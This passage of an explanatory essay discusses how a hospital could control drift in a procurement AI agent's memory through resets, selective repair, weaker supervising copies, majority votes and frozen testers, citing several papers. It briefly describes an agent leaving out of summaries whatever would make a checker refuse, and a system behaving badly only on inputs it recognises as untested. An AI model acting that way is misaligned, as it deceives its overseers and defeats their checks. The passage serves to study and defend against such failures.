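A test can also pass because the agent never read the new material. One update by Yu and colleagues had no clear effect, and the log showed that the skills never reached the model in the 86 test tasks. The hospital should check the retrieval log before it interprets an unchanged result. It also has to repeat the tests when it replaces the model. The same skills, transferred without changes, raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate by 17.8 points but Gemini 3.7 Flash's by only 4.8.

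Average scores can hide serious losses. *D²ACCI* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests old and new memory settings on the same questions and tracks protected groups of questions separately. If the average improves but a protected group gets worse, its rule is to accept the change and monitor it. A hospital needs a stricter rule. Fifty better price comparisons would not make up for one order from an unlicensed supplier, so any confirmed loss on the licence tests should block the change.

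### Objections to resetting and checking

A reset can discard knowledge that the agent needs. *AGI and Lock-in* accepts that AI systems cannot all be reset constantly and still be competent. It suggests frequent resets only for systems whose tasks need little accumulated context, and supervision and retesting for the others.

A more selective repair retires only the bad records and whatever the agent derived from them. In *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested one on 150 simulated cases in which the faulty records were already known. After the removal, their software repeated only the steps those records had affected. It corrected the answer in 85.3% of cases and kept all the sound records. A broader repair run by a language model corrected only 77.3%, but the mistake later recurred in 12.1% of cases, compared with 26.6% after the selective repair.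 The hospital should therefore keep testing for the old mistake after fixing the order.

*AGI and Lock-in* also notes that frequently resetting human minds would raise severe ethical problems, and that AI systems might have interests that matter morally too, a question it leaves open.

A supervisor that knows less may reject a sound decision. For example, a copy that never received the licence notice would see no reason for the agent to abandon the cheapest supplier. The paper says such supervisors may misjudge an action's value but are still likely to prevent catastrophic ones. It also suggests letting them question the better-informed system about its reasoning. At the hospital, the checker should receive the regulator's original notice, because the agent could leave out of a summary whatever would have led to a refusal. To counter such omissions, the paper proposes having other systems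 search for accurate summaries that would make the checker object.

Taking a majority vote among more copies doesn't correct a flaw they all share. If five copies each independently make a mistake 10% of the time, the majority is wrong in only 0.9% of cases. If they all misread the same clause because they have the same weights, the majority is wrong as often as one copy. The paper recommends majority votes only against random drift. For systematic flaws, it relies on extensive testing and tools that reveal what a system is computing. A different model may catch some of these errors, although models trained on similar text can share mistakes.

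Testers might also drift if they read the same material as the system they are testing. The paper argues that a few unaffected testers could report the drift and have all the others reset. Clearing a frozen tester's context resets it completely, but a document that misled it once is likely to mislead it again.

Some inputs are also impossible to test in advance. The paper mentions long histories that would take a lot of resources to simulate, and warns that a system able to recognise such inputs could behave badly only when it receives them. It proposes supervising the system closely whenever they appear. A saved memory store partly solves this problem, because testers can load a year of real history in seconds, though they can't load history that hasn't accumulated yet.

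As a last resort, the paper suggests that if some information keeps causing disagreement or apparent drift, a cautious institution could train weak AI systems to recognise it and keep it away from other systems. The most troubling objection is that this would also preserve a mistaken goal. The paper acknowledges that its methods can suppress changes that come from reflection and learning, which many people would want. It offers no way to block only the bad changes, since it argues that keeping goals stable is feasible, not that it is desirable.

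For example, the pharmacist noted that "lowest cost" includes wasted medicines. A copy of the agent without this note would keep buying large packs and might conclude that the agent had abandoned its goal by choosing small ones. If the hospital automatically blocked every record that caused such a disagreement, it would keep paying for medicines it throws away. It should instead hold the record back until the pharmacist decides whether the agent or the original wording of its goal was wrong.
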